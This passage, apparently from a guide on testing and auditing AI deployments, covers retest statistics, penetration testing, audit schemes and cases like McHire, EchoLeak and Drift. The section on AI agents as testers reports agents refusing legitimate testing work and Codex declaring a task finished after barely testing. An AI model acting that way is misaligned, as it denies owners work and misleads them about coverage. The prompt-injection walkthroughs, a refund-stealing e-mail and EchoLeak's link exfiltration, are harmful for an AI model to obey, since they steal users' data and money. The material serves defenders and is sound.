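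A useful entry in the report might read: "Any customer can send an e-mail that makes the assistant request a refund to a new card. This happened in 3 of 50 tries on 12 September, with both filters on, and the refund tool paid all three. We attach the e-mail, the 50 responses, the system prompt, and the model's version and settings." The entry separates the model's occasional mistake from the flaw in the refund tool, which paid every one of these requests.

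Some attacks also succeed only partly. Harguess and Ward give the example of an input that lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10%, and say the testers must judge whether this matters for the system's purpose. It might not matter in a filter that sorts e-mails by subject, but it probably would in one meant to catch fraud.

Careless teams are most likely to mislead themselves when retesting. Suppose an attack e-mail succeeded in 3 of 50 attempts. If the developers change nothing and the testers send it ten more times, there is a 54% chance that all ten attempts will fail and the fault will seem fixed. Even 50 failed attempts in a row are weaker evidence than they look. If a repair had no effect and the three successes fell at random among 100 attempts, all three would fall in the first 50 about 12% of the time.

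The owner should instead decide what success rate would be acceptable and set the number of tries by the same 3/*n* rule as in an adversarial test. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the testers need about 300 independent tries without a success, and for 0.1%, about 3,000. If a try succeeds, the testers shouldn't keep restarting until they get a clean run, because with repeated chances to pass, the 95% confidence would no longer hold.

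A filter that blocks only the exact wording of the original e-mail would pass this retest, but an attacker could get past it by rewording the e-mail. The testers should therefore also write variations before the repair begins and keep them from the developers until the repair is finished.

The shop can avoid much of this work by making the refund tool pay only the original card. The testers can check that rule by sending a few forbidden requests and reading the code. The report could then mark the theft as fixed but list the model's weakness as open, since the same e-mail might work with a tool the shop adds later.

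### Penetrate and patch

In studies for the US Air Force, James Anderson in 1972 and Paul Karger and Roger Schell in 1974 criticised an approach later called "penetrate and patch". Testers break into a system, the owner repairs the flaws they used, and the process repeats until the testers can no longer break in. But they may fail only because of their own limits. Nobody knows how many flaws remain, and an attacker needs only one. On this view, it is better to design a system around a small core that controls all access and that people can examine completely.

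*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) provides some evidence for the criticism. Lin, Jones and colleagues asked ten professionals to each spend at least ten hours testing the same university network of about 8,000 machines. Together, the ten found 49 different vulnerabilities. Most testers found the same two, but most of the others were each found by only one or two people. The two most productive testers found 13 each. If the university had hired only one of those two and fixed everything that person reported, 36 of the 49 vulnerabilities would have remained, along with any that all ten had missed.

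The university's network was huge and the testers had little time, so a shop with one server should expect better coverage. The scoring also rewarded difficult attacks, which may have led some testers to pass over easy flaws. But the small overlap in findings suggests that a second tester would often find something new, and that the shop shouldn't treat one person's clean report as conclusive.

Defenders of penetration testing can reply that it was never supposed to prove security. GSA's guide states that a test "cannot prove there are no vulnerabilities to a system", and warns against using the findings without other work, such as analysing the system's design and checking its configuration. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the goal should be to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. They recommend repeated rounds of testing and repair, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language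 models, though they acknowledge that repairs can introduce new risks. They expect prompt injection to become much less of a problem without disappearing, as buffer overflows did after layers of defence were added. A buffer overflow is an old flaw in which a program accepts more input than it has room for.

The reply about cost is convincing for the shop, where a fraudster stands to gain $50 at a time, but much less convincing for a system that a government might want to break into. Its strength also depends on what the owner does with a finding. If the shop only retrains a model or adjusts a filter to resist the testers' e-mail, a fraudster can write a different one, and the shop is doing what the critics of the 1970s complained about. Scarfone and colleagues tell organisations to look for the root cause of each finding. Isolating FFmpeg and limiting the refund tool address root causes.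 They also follow the critics' advice about design, because a refund tool with four rules is small enough to check, while nobody can fully examine a language model.

### AI agents as penetration testers

Lin and colleagues also had AI agents test the university's network. The best version of their own system, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It submitted 11 findings in the ten hours that counted, and nine were valid.

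The ranking depends on how the researchers scored the findings:

total score = sum over all findings of (technical complexity + severity)

Severity scores ranged from 1 point for a mainly informational finding to 8 for a critical vulnerability. Testers earned full credit for complexity only if they exploited the flaw, and slightly less if they only verified it. ARTEMIS would have come third on the number of valid findings alone, behind the two people who found 13 each.

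The best version cost $59 an hour to run. A cheaper version, at $18 an hour, also submitted 11 findings, but only 55% were valid. Eight of the ten professionals submitted no invalid findings. The researchers compare these costs with $60 an hour for a professional. *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) cites a similar average salary of $53 an hour, but reports that testing firms typically charge customers $100 to $300 an hour, which is more than either version costs to run. In that paper's own experiment, an agent using OpenAI's o1 model cost an average of $17.47 for each account it fully took over.

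These prices exclude the wages of the people who work alongside an agent. Someone has to discard the false findings, and in Lin and colleagues' study a researcher watched the agents at all times, ready to stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network. A shop that ran an agent on its live payment system without such supervision would save one person's wages but take a considerable risk.

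The agents also missed things, and they struggled with tasks that required a graphical interface, which could matter for a shop whose staff manage refunds through web pages. Some other agents did much worse than ARTEMIS. Two refused the task and another got stuck early, so none of the three found anything. OpenAI's Codex declared itself finished in under 20 minutes. An owner might take its short report to mean that the network was in good condition, even though the agent had barely tested it.

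*From Controlled to the Wild* (2026) warns that agents chosen for their scores in capture-the-flag exercises, puzzles in which the agent has to reach a single target, can "fail silently on realistic targets" that have many vulnerabilities. *Shell or Nothing* (2025) also concludes that current benchmarks overestimate how well agents would do against real systems. Lin and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in two agents, ARTEMIS and a simpler one. On a set of capture-the-flag puzzles, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% and the simpler agent 45.9%, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. On the university's network, however, ARTEMIS scored 53.2 and the simpler agent 19.4. Each agent ran there only once with GPT-5, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

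The models in that comparison date from 2025, and more recent evidence suggests that AI has become much better at finding flaws. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites a report by Mozilla on its use of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes in its Firefox browser in April 2026, up from an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. The public catalogue of known vulnerabilities also grew by record amounts in March and April 2026, though the totals don't show how many of the flaws AI found. Finding flaws in a browser is also a narrower task than breaking into a deployment, where the way in may be a weak password.

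Reports that take little effort to produce can create a lot of work for the people who receive them. In early 2026, the volunteers behind cURL, a networking tool that runs on billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because AI-generated reports had overwhelmed them. They had tried submission forms, detectors of AI-written text and checks on reporters' reputations, but none worked well enough. People can still report flaws without payment, and *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* says the number of reports hasn't fallen.

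The shop would face the same problem on a smaller scale if it bought an agent that produced 40 alarming findings a week, with nobody to check them. It would do better to have the agent demonstrate each finding on a copy of the assistant, and to pay a person to confirm the serious ones. Scarfone and colleagues suggested in 2008 that one penetration test a year might be enough, given the cost and the risk of damage, with cheaper scans in between. GSA also runs smaller tests that cover only what has changed in an application. An agent could make such tests affordable each time the shop adds a tool or changes a permission, rather than leaving a new fault for up to a year.

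## Security audits of an AI deployment

Auditors check, for example, whether the shop reviews its refund limit every month, closes the accounts of people who leave and repairs the flaws that testers report. They use records, interviews and direct checks of the settings, usually without attacking anything. A penetration test can show that an intruder could have raised the refund limit in September, but it doesn't show whether the shop follows these practices.

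The four elements of an audit are criteria, evidence, independence and an opinion. The criteria are the requirements the auditor checks the shop against. "The shop closes a leaver's account within one working day" is a usable criterion, but "The shop manages accounts well" isn't, because two auditors could examine the same accounts and disagree. The evidence might be the payroll list of leavers and the account system's record of when each account closed. A manager's assurance that accounts are always closed on time is much weaker.

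An independent auditor didn't build or run the controls and gains nothing from a good result. The auditor's opinion is a signed conclusion about whether the shop met the criteria, with any exceptions noted. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion. If the developer who wrote the refund tool checks it against a list, the shop gets a useful self-assessment, but outsiders have less reason to rely on it.

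### Auditing controls and auditing code

Programmers often use "security audit" in a different sense, to mean reading source code closely to find flaws. A reader of the refund tool's code might notice that it compares the amount with the $50 limit before converting the currency, so a refund of £50 gets through. A code audit produces a list of flaws, much like a penetration test in which the testers have the code.

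An audit of controls examines how the shop handles its code, such as whether a second person reviews each change before it goes live. That reviewer might still approve the currency flaw, and a shop without reviews might have good code by luck. The shop could audit the refund tool's code, since the tool is short and handles money, and audit its controls to find out whether next year's changes are likely to get a proper check.

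### Design and operation

Auditors ask whether a control would meet the criterion if everyone followed it (its design effectiveness) and whether it worked throughout the period under review (its operating effectiveness). Suppose the shop requires a second person to approve any refund above $50. If the software lets people approve their own requests, the design is faulty. If the software prevents this but a supervisor shared her password during the December rush, the control failed in operation.

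The distinction affects the fix. During the red team's exercise, an alert went unread from Friday night to Monday morning. The shop must change the rota if it had no weekend cover, but a new rota won't help if somebody was assigned to that weekend and didn't look.

An auditor can check a control's design in a day by following one refund from start to finish. Checking its operation requires months of records, and auditors usually examine only a sample. Suppose staff paid 900 large refunds between April and September, and the auditor picks 25 at random and finds a proper approval for each. By the formula for malicious e-mails that all fail, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 11% of the 900, or around 100 refunds, lack an approval. A clean sample of 60 would lower the limit to about 5%.

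Sampling detects repeated lapses well but often misses rare events. If a dishonest supervisor added one fraudulent refund to the 900, a sample of 25 would include it less than 3% of the time. When the records are digital, a program can compare all 900 refunds with their approvals, although it would miss a refund that someone paid outside the system.

### SOC 2 and the ISO standards

Few businesses can send an auditor into the AI company that supplies their model. They usually rely on audits the supplier has already commissioned, and the supplier's website may mention audits against SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 or ISO/IEC 42001.

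SOC 2 is a report defined by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). An accounting firm examines a service company's controls against the AICPA's criteria for security. The company can add criteria for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the correct processing of data. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers their operation over a period, often three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and any exceptions.

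The two ISO standards concern management systems, meaning the way an organisation identifies risks, assigns responsibility, chooses controls and checks its own work. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001 covers the responsible development and use of AI. If a certification body finds the management system adequate, it typically issues a three-year certificate and returns every year for a smaller audit.

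| Scheme | What a good result covers | What the shop still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type I | The design of the chosen controls on one date | Whether staff followed them the week after |
| SOC 2 Type II | Their design and operation over a stated period | Whether the model obeys a malicious e-mail |
| ISO/IEC 27001 | A system for managing information security risks | Whether the company accepted a risk that the shop would not |
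| ISO/IEC 42001 | A system for managing the development or use of AI | Whether a particular model or product is secure |

None of the schemes sets a maximum attack success rate. ISO/IEC 42001 covers security but also matters such as the effects of AI on people and society, and its certificate is no substitute for one under ISO/IEC 27001. Buyers may take ISO/IEC 42001 for the most relevant to security because it has "AI" in its title.

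The scope of an audit matters as much as the scheme. An AI company's SOC 2 report might cover the service through which customers reach its models but leave out a new agent product or the cloud company that hosts everything. These reports also list controls that customers must run themselves, such as protecting their keys. If the shop's engineer publishes a key online, a thief can use it even though the AI company's clean report is still accurate. The shop should therefore ask for the report itself, check its dates and exceptions, and find out which duties fall to the shop, though companies with good audit results still suffer breaches.

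### An audit of the support assistant

Suppose the shop hires an auditor to examine its assistant from April to September. The auditor uses the shop's written rules and the applicable parts of the NSA's guidance as criteria. The table lists six questions, with invented findings.

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the shop know which models and suppliers it uses? | The shop's inventory, its invoices and the server's outgoing connections | A translation company that isn't in the inventory receives every foreign-language e-mail |
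| Who can change the system prompt? | The list of accounts with editing rights and the history of changes | Nine people can edit it, though the rules name two, and 3 of 14 changes had no second approval |
| Do the tools' permissions match what the assistant needs? | The permission settings and the assistant's job description | The assistant can delete customers' accounts, a permission left over from a trial |
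| Did the shop close old accounts? | The payroll list of leavers and the list of active accounts | 3 of 40 leavers still have working accounts |
| Could the shop reconstruct an incident from its logs? | An attempt to reconstruct one refund from April | The shop deletes the record of retrieved passages after 14 days |
| Did the shop repair what earlier tests found? | Test reports, repair records and retests | The shop closed one finding after ten clean tries, with no change to the system |

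A simulated attack could have revealed some of this. A red team playing the former contractor would discover that his account still works, and a penetration tester who listed the assistant's tools would probably notice that it can delete accounts. But an attacker needs only one way in, so the red team might never look for the other two open accounts. If it did look but failed to guess a password, it couldn't tell that the account was open. The auditor finds all three by comparing two lists, without knowing any passwords.

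An auditor should avoid sampling when a full comparison is easy. In this check, a random sample of 10 of the 40 leavers would have a 41% chance of missing all three open accounts.

The auditor can ask for the shop's contract with its translation company and check whether it limits how long the company keeps customers' e-mails. Attackers can't check this, though they may notice that the shop's server contacts the company. This part of the audit should also cover the AI company's terms, because the shop needs to know whether it will get notice before a new model replaces the one it tested.

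Even if all three unapproved changes to the system prompt were improvements, they suggest that a harmful change could also go live without anyone checking it. A red team that took over an editor's account could show what someone might do with it now, but not that the shop had ignored its own rule three times.

To test the logs, the auditor picks a refund from April and asks for all the records behind it: the e-mail, the system prompt at the time, the retrieved passages, the model version, the model's request to the refund tool and the tool's decision. The shop can produce everything except the passages, which are no longer in the log. If a fraudster had planted instructions in a product review and a customer had complained a month later, nobody could tell which review the model had read. A two-week simulated attack would not reveal this problem if the defenders reviewed it immediately, because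 the passages would still be in the log.

The closed finding is the malicious e-mail that worked in 3 of 50 tries. The repair record is marked "fixed", but the only evidence is that the e-mail failed in ten tries, which is too few to show that an attack that rarely works has been stopped. A red team that sent the e-mail once more could also be misled by a failure, but an auditor can see from the record that nothing was repaired.

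Simulated attacks therefore can't reveal the missing contract, the unapproved changes or the thin evidence for the repair, and would probably miss how briefly the logs were kept. These findings concern what people agreed, recorded or neglected to do. But an auditor who found no exceptions in any of the six areas still wouldn't know whether a new kind of e-mail could fool the model.

### Criteria that lag and opinions that expire

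An audit's criteria can only include attacks that somebody already knows about. The current edition of ISO/IEC 27001 came out in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT, and doesn't mention prompt injection. A company can add prompt injection to its own list of risks, and a good auditor will ask about it if the company hasn't, but the standard leaves much to the judgement of both. Before Weiss and colleagues showed how to read encrypted chatbot replies by their length, an auditor would probably have checked only that the chatbot used encryption.

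Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a correct audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks if the model, its software or its users' behaviour changes. They propose that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would periodically examine slow-moving matters such as management, return after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor settings that change quickly.

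The shop could apply this idea to its own audit. The finding on how it closes accounts might hold for a year if the procedure and the staff stay the same, but a finding about the assistant's permissions should lapse as soon as a developer adds a tool.

Companies may also do only enough to meet the criteria. A company that must "review access every quarter" can satisfy the auditor with four signed forms, even if the manager signed each one without reading it. Brundage and colleagues worry that audits of AI companies could become this kind of "checkbox exercise". They want auditors to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's, and to prevent companies from gaming some of the criteria.

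### The client pays

The shop being audited chooses and pays its auditor, so an auditor who reports too many exceptions may lose the work next year. Accountants who audit companies' financial statements have the same problem. The usual safeguards are rules on conflicts of interest and a body that inspects the auditors, such as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board in the United States. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to withdraw accreditation.

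Brundage and colleagues also recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between a company and its auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. Governments could do the audits, but they doubt that one should rely entirely on governments for the necessary expertise and speed.

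Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could benefit if audits became common. Their case for more auditing therefore deserves scrutiny, though their proposals for policing auditors would also restrict organisations like their own.

### How much the auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) argues that many AI audits give the auditor too little access. The paper uses "audit" broadly, for any structured evaluation of how well models and methods meet set aims. Many of the audits it discusses would count as adversarial tests by the definitions above, but limited access affects both audits and adversarial tests.

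A black-box auditor, like a black-box penetration tester, can't see inside the system. A white-box auditor can inspect a model's weights and internal calculations, and can train it further. Casper and colleagues add "outside-the-box" access to information about how people built and run the system, such as source code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

Some of their objections to black-box access apply to any test with a limited set of inputs, which can miss rare failures or give a high score to a model tuned to the test. They add that a black-box auditor can't study the system's parts separately. If the shop's assistant ignores a malicious e-mail, the auditor can't tell whether the model resisted it or a filter blocked it, and so doesn't know what would happen if a fraudster got past the filter.

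White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues take the example of a model that might flatter users by adapting its answers to their politics. A black-box auditor can only try examples, but a white-box auditor could check whether the model's internal calculations distinguish conservative users from liberal ones. If they don't, the model can't adapt its answers to a user's politics. Further training can also reveal abilities that a developer has suppressed, because training on a small number of harmful examples can undo much of a model's safety training.

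The case for white-box access is less clear when the goal is to find attacks on language models. Casper and colleagues accept that some black-box methods compete well with white-box ones and that people have written some of the most effective attacks. They value white-box attacks partly because these find different failures, such as those triggered by apparently nonsensical strings that no person would think of trying. They also say that thoroughly analyzing large models is an unsolved problem, so an auditor with the weights still can't read a model the way a programmer reads code.

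*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) puts more weight on what black-box access can do. It treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because the auditor sees how the actual system behaves instead of reading a description of it. Auditors can easily query an AI system repeatedly, use the same method on different kinds of model, and avoid some of the risks of deeper access. The two papers are compatible, since the minimum for an informative audit may be insufficient for a rigorous one, but they leave open which claims require more than black-box access.

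The access an auditor needs seems to depend largely on the kind of claim being audited. To give an opinion on how the shop closes accounts or approves changes, an auditor needs outside-the-box access, which the shop can easily grant. The shop couldn't provide the model's weights, but the audit described above didn't need them. When an AI company claims to have removed a dangerous ability from its model, an auditor can't establish that with queries alone.

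AI companies have a legitimate reason to be careful about giving auditors access to a model's weights, because a leak could expose trade secrets and help criminals. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through an interface that prevents copying or work in a secure room at the company. They point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear sites. They note that companies have strong incentives to limit access unless the law requires it. While lobbying on the EU's AI law in 2021, Google asserted that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

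In a frontier AI audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, outsiders with deep and secure access to non-public information rigorously verify claims by the developers of the most capable systems and evaluate the developers' practices against relevant standards. They propose four AI Assurance Levels to make the depth of an audit explicit. At level 1, which they consider the peak of current practice, auditors depend heavily on what the company provides and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, their near-term goal for the most advanced developers, auditors see more private information, take less on trust and examine risks across the company. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues say levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible.

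Their audits would cover the whole organisation, including computing hardware, management and models that only employees use. They call judging the whole organisation by one component an "abstraction error".

### Illinois, California and the White House

In July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies this requirement to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must be audited every year from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the corresponding laws in California and New York don't require independent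 audits.

The auditor checks compliance with the section of the Act on managing catastrophic risks. These are risks that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it tests for dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. The developer therefore writes many of the criteria for its own audit, and it can comply more easily with a vague framework than with a strict one.

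The Act's provisions on evidence are stronger. Auditors get all the materials they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. The Act doesn't specify whether they may examine the model's weights. Their report must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and explain any material departures from the rules. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes a wider shift from asking companies to document their processes to asking them to show that the processes work as intended, which auditors would recognise as a shift from design to operation.

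Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still selects and pays the auditor, but can't make payment depend on the result. The lead auditor signs the report, and the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

California's AB 1405 (CalMatters, 2026) requires a state agency to open a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. The law doesn't itself require any company to have an audit, and registration doesn't mean that the state endorses the auditor.

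Registered auditors may not evaluate their own work. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who, as an employee of the client in the previous 12 months, had a significant role in what is being audited. People can't seek or accept a job with a client while they are auditing it. An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from working for the client for 12 months after the audit, but the final version dropped this. Licensed accountants may follow their profession's rules on independence instead.

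The law also requires each report to describe material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Casper and colleagues had argued that nobody can interpret an audit properly without this information. With it, readers can tell, for example, whether an auditor who reported no problems had examined the system's logs.

Another California bill, SB 813, sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told MLex (2026) that she expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

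On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight: controls on their models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee.

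Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the external auditor assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". The accord sets no common criteria for what a company should intend, although the signatories plan to develop standards together. It also doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers quoted by The Western Journal includes a promise to publish them.

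Neither the Illinois audit duty nor the accord applies to the kettle shop, but one or both may apply to its AI company. From 2028, the shop's owner might be able to read that company's audit report and learn how well it protects its unreleased models. The report wouldn't cover the nine people who can edit the shop's system prompt or the three former workers who can still log in.

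## Real failures and the tests that could have found them

Once people know that a staff account had the password 123456, almost any test seems like it should have caught the problem. Hindsight affects every claim that a test "would have found" a real failure in the same way. Before the failure, the testers would have had thousands of places to look without knowing which one mattered. The tests of the university network also showed that one skilled person may find a flaw that most others miss.

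One way to limit the problem is to ask whether a test of ordinary scope, planned by someone who didn't know about the flaw, would have looked where the flaw was. If the organisation had already paid for tests, what those tests missed is better evidence than a guess about tests nobody ran.

### McHire and the password 123456

About 90% of McDonald's franchisees recruit through McHire, a website where a chatbot called Olivia asks applicants for their contact details and preferred shifts and gives them a personality test. The hiring software company Paradox.ai built the site. Security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry got curious about it after reading complaints on Reddit that the bot gave nonsensical answers. *Would you like an IDOR with that?*, on ian.sh, describes the few hours they spent examining it.

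They applied for a job at their local McDonald's and tried prompt injection on the chatbot, Olivia. The injection failed, apparently because the bot could only choose from prepared replies. They also found nothing useful in the requests that an applicant's browser sends to the server.

They then tried the page where restaurant owners log in. It directed McDonald's staff to single sign-on, a central login for many services, but it also had a small link for "Paradox team members". The researchers typed 123456 as both the username and the password, and became administrators of a test restaurant. Its only employees worked for Paradox, and the researchers still hadn't seen any real applicant's data.

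To learn how the site worked from the restaurant's side, they applied for one of the test restaurant's jobs and opened their own application. The browser fetched it by sending the server a number, about 64,185,742. When they lowered the number, the server returned another applicant's name, e-mail address, telephone number and home address, along with a token for logging in as that person. Any logged-in user could read any applicant's record, whichever restaurant it belonged to. Security testers call this flaw an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR.

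Carroll and Curry reported their findings on 30 June 2025. Paradox published no contact for security reports, so they e-mailed people more or less at random. The password stopped working within two hours, and Paradox confirmed the next evening that it had resolved the issues.

The researchers put the number of exposed applicants at more than 64 million, which matches the number on their own job application. Paradox replied in *Responsible Security Update* (2025) that most of the chat records contained no personal information, although five of the seven records the researchers downloaded did. Both claims can be true. If half of all the records contained personal information, a random seven would include at least five of them about 23% of the time, and the researchers' seven weren't random. It is fair to say that the flaw exposed up to 64 million records, but nobody has shown that 64 million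 people's details leaked. Paradox is confident from its logs that nobody else used the account.

Two faults combined here. Paradox had left an old account open with a very weak password, which is a failure of configuration and organisation, and the server didn't check who owned a record, which is an ordinary software flaw. The password alone gave access only to a test restaurant, and the researchers needed an account before they could change the record number.

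Paradox announced in February 2019 that it had completed audits against ISO 27001 and SOC 2 Type II, according to the computer crime news site Krebs on Security (2025). It also had annual penetration tests. Nobody had logged into the test account since 2019, and although Paradox tightened its password rules after creating the account, it never updated the account's password. Paradox admits that none of its penetration tests found the issue.

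When Krebs on Security asked how Paradox had passed its audits, the company answered that in 2019 it didn't hold its contractors to the security standards it followed internally. That suggests the audits were too narrow, because auditors could have given a correct opinion on employees' accounts without examining the ones contractors used. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since Paradox doesn't say who set up the test account. People were also still using the account in early 2019, so it wasn't yet abandoned, and an audit from that year couldn't cover the next six years.

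It is harder to explain why the penetration tests missed the flaw, and Paradox hasn't published their scope. A tester with accounts at two restaurants would normally try to open one restaurant's records from the other, and changing a number in a request is one of the first methods to try. Unless the faulty part of the site was new, the testers probably had no access to it or spent little time on it.

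Olivia might have done very well on an adversarial test, which would have revealed neither fault. An audit could have found the account in any later year by listing active accounts with the dates of their last logins, though it would probably have missed the flaw in the server. A penetration test that included the staff login and a restaurant's account should have found both faults. A red team playing a thief who wanted applicants' data should have found them too, since two outsiders with no inside information needed only a few hours.

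A red team's threat research might also have found stolen Paradox passwords. Using services that collect stolen data, Krebs on Security found that malware had taken hundreds of passwords from a Paradox developer's device at about the time of the McHire report. The developer had at one point used the same seven-digit password for Paradox accounts belonging to several large customers, including Pepsi and Lockheed Martin. There are only ten million seven-digit passwords, and a computer can check them all against a stolen password database almost instantly. Paradox says that few of the stolen passwords still worked, but the discovery makes it harder to believe that the password 123456 was an isolated oversight.

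McDonald's could also have asked its supplier about default passwords before trusting it with applicants' data. Communications of the ACM quotes Adam Pilton of the security company Heimdal as saying these failures often occur when customer and supplier each assume the other will check.

### EchoLeak and the e-mail nobody had to click

The model at McHire leaked no data, but in other cases the model is one step in the attack. Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's e-mails and documents. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal data from Copilot by sending a single e-mail, an attack they named EchoLeak. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

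The attacker sends an e-mail containing instructions for the model. Copilot uses retrieval-augmented generation, so it may later retrieve that e-mail along with private material. The model follows the instructions and puts some of the private material into the web address of a link in its reply. When a person or program opens that address, the data goes to the attacker's server. Willison (2025) notes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that a dozen products had already suffered attacks of this type. These attacks usually require someone to click the link, but Aim Labs found a version that didn't depend on any particular action by the user.

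EchoLeak was possible because Copilot had access to private data, read untrusted text and had a way to send data out. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta", and removing any one of the three would have stopped the theft. Copilot has strict permission rules, but the model that obeyed the stranger's e-mail was working for an employee who was allowed to read the material. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports the researchers' objection that an e-mail from someone without privileges shouldn't be able to affect privileged data at all.

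Microsoft rated the EchoLeak flaw critical, with a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and said that customers didn't need to take any action. It also said that no attacker had accessed users' sensitive data, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users*. Researchers demonstrated the vulnerability, but there is no known theft. The researchers claim it was the first "zero-click" attack on an AI system. They work for an AI security firm, according to SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

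Penetration testers could have checked whether a reply could carry data out of the company. As with the shop's refund tool, they could have bypassed the model and written its reply themselves, with harmless data in a link to their own server, then watched whether the application contacted that server. An adversarial test of the model would have shown only that it sometimes obeys instructions in e-mails, which Microsoft would already have known in 2025.

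Red teaming suits this case best, because a team told to obtain a confidential document using only e-mail would have had to find every step of the attack. The team might not have succeeded. Microsoft's own red team already knew the general idea, as its example of the e-mail assistant shows, but somebody still had to find the version that worked on this product. An auditor would probably have found the permissions set as Microsoft intended. Even if the company had listed prompt injection as a risk, the attack could still have been possible.

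### The stolen Drift tokens

In August 2025, thieves copied data from hundreds of customers of Drift, an AI chat agent that talks to visitors on company websites. Salesloft, a sales software company, had bought the firm behind Drift the previous year, The Record reports. Drift connects to a customer's other software with tokens, which are digital keys that let one program use another without a password. The thieves used stolen tokens to get the data.

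The thieves had been in Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service that stores programmers' code, since as early as March. By June they had downloaded code and added a guest user, according to CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access*. They then got into Drift's cloud systems and took the tokens. From 8 to 18 August they exported large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, where companies keep records of their own customers. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), Google's report on the campaign, describes how the thieves searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of over 700 organisations that might be affected.

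Cloudflare (2025) describes the theft in detail from the victim's side. A thief logged into its Salesforce records on 12 August with the credential that Drift used, and spent several days counting and mapping what was there. On 17 August the thief copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, then deleted the export job to hide the theft. Cloudflare began responding on 23 August, when Salesforce and Salesloft notified it. It could reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs, but nobody had acted on that evidence at the time. The stolen text included 104 Cloudflare access tokens, because customers sometimes paste them into support requests. Cloudflare replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

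The same thieves tried a stolen token on Okta, a company that sells login software, and failed. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) explains that the company had set its Salesforce account to accept connections only from approved network addresses. Okta has an interest in advertising its defences, but its description is specific, and the attempts in its logs matched the clues Google had published.

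Many customers don't set the same limit because the work is manual and needs information from every supplier, CyberScoop reports, and Okta says that many suppliers don't offer the feature. From late October 2025, after the earlier theft had been widely reported, thieves broke into another supplier, Gainsight, and used its tokens in the same way, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

The theft is best classed as a failure of configuration and organisation. Larsen and colleagues found no vulnerability in the core Salesforce platform, which accepted the tokens because they were valid. This classification is provisional because a software flaw may have helped the thieves get into Salesloft's GitHub account. Salesloft hadn't explained how they got in when CyberScoop reported on the investigation. No published account implicates the chatbot's model in the theft.

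Salesloft's certificates didn't protect its customers. Its *Security & Compliance* page lists annual SOC 2 Type 2 examinations for Salesloft and Drift, an ISO 27001 certificate, a yearly assessment by outside consultants and a bug bounty. The page describes general practice, so it doesn't show which of these checks covered the storage of Drift's tokens in 2025.

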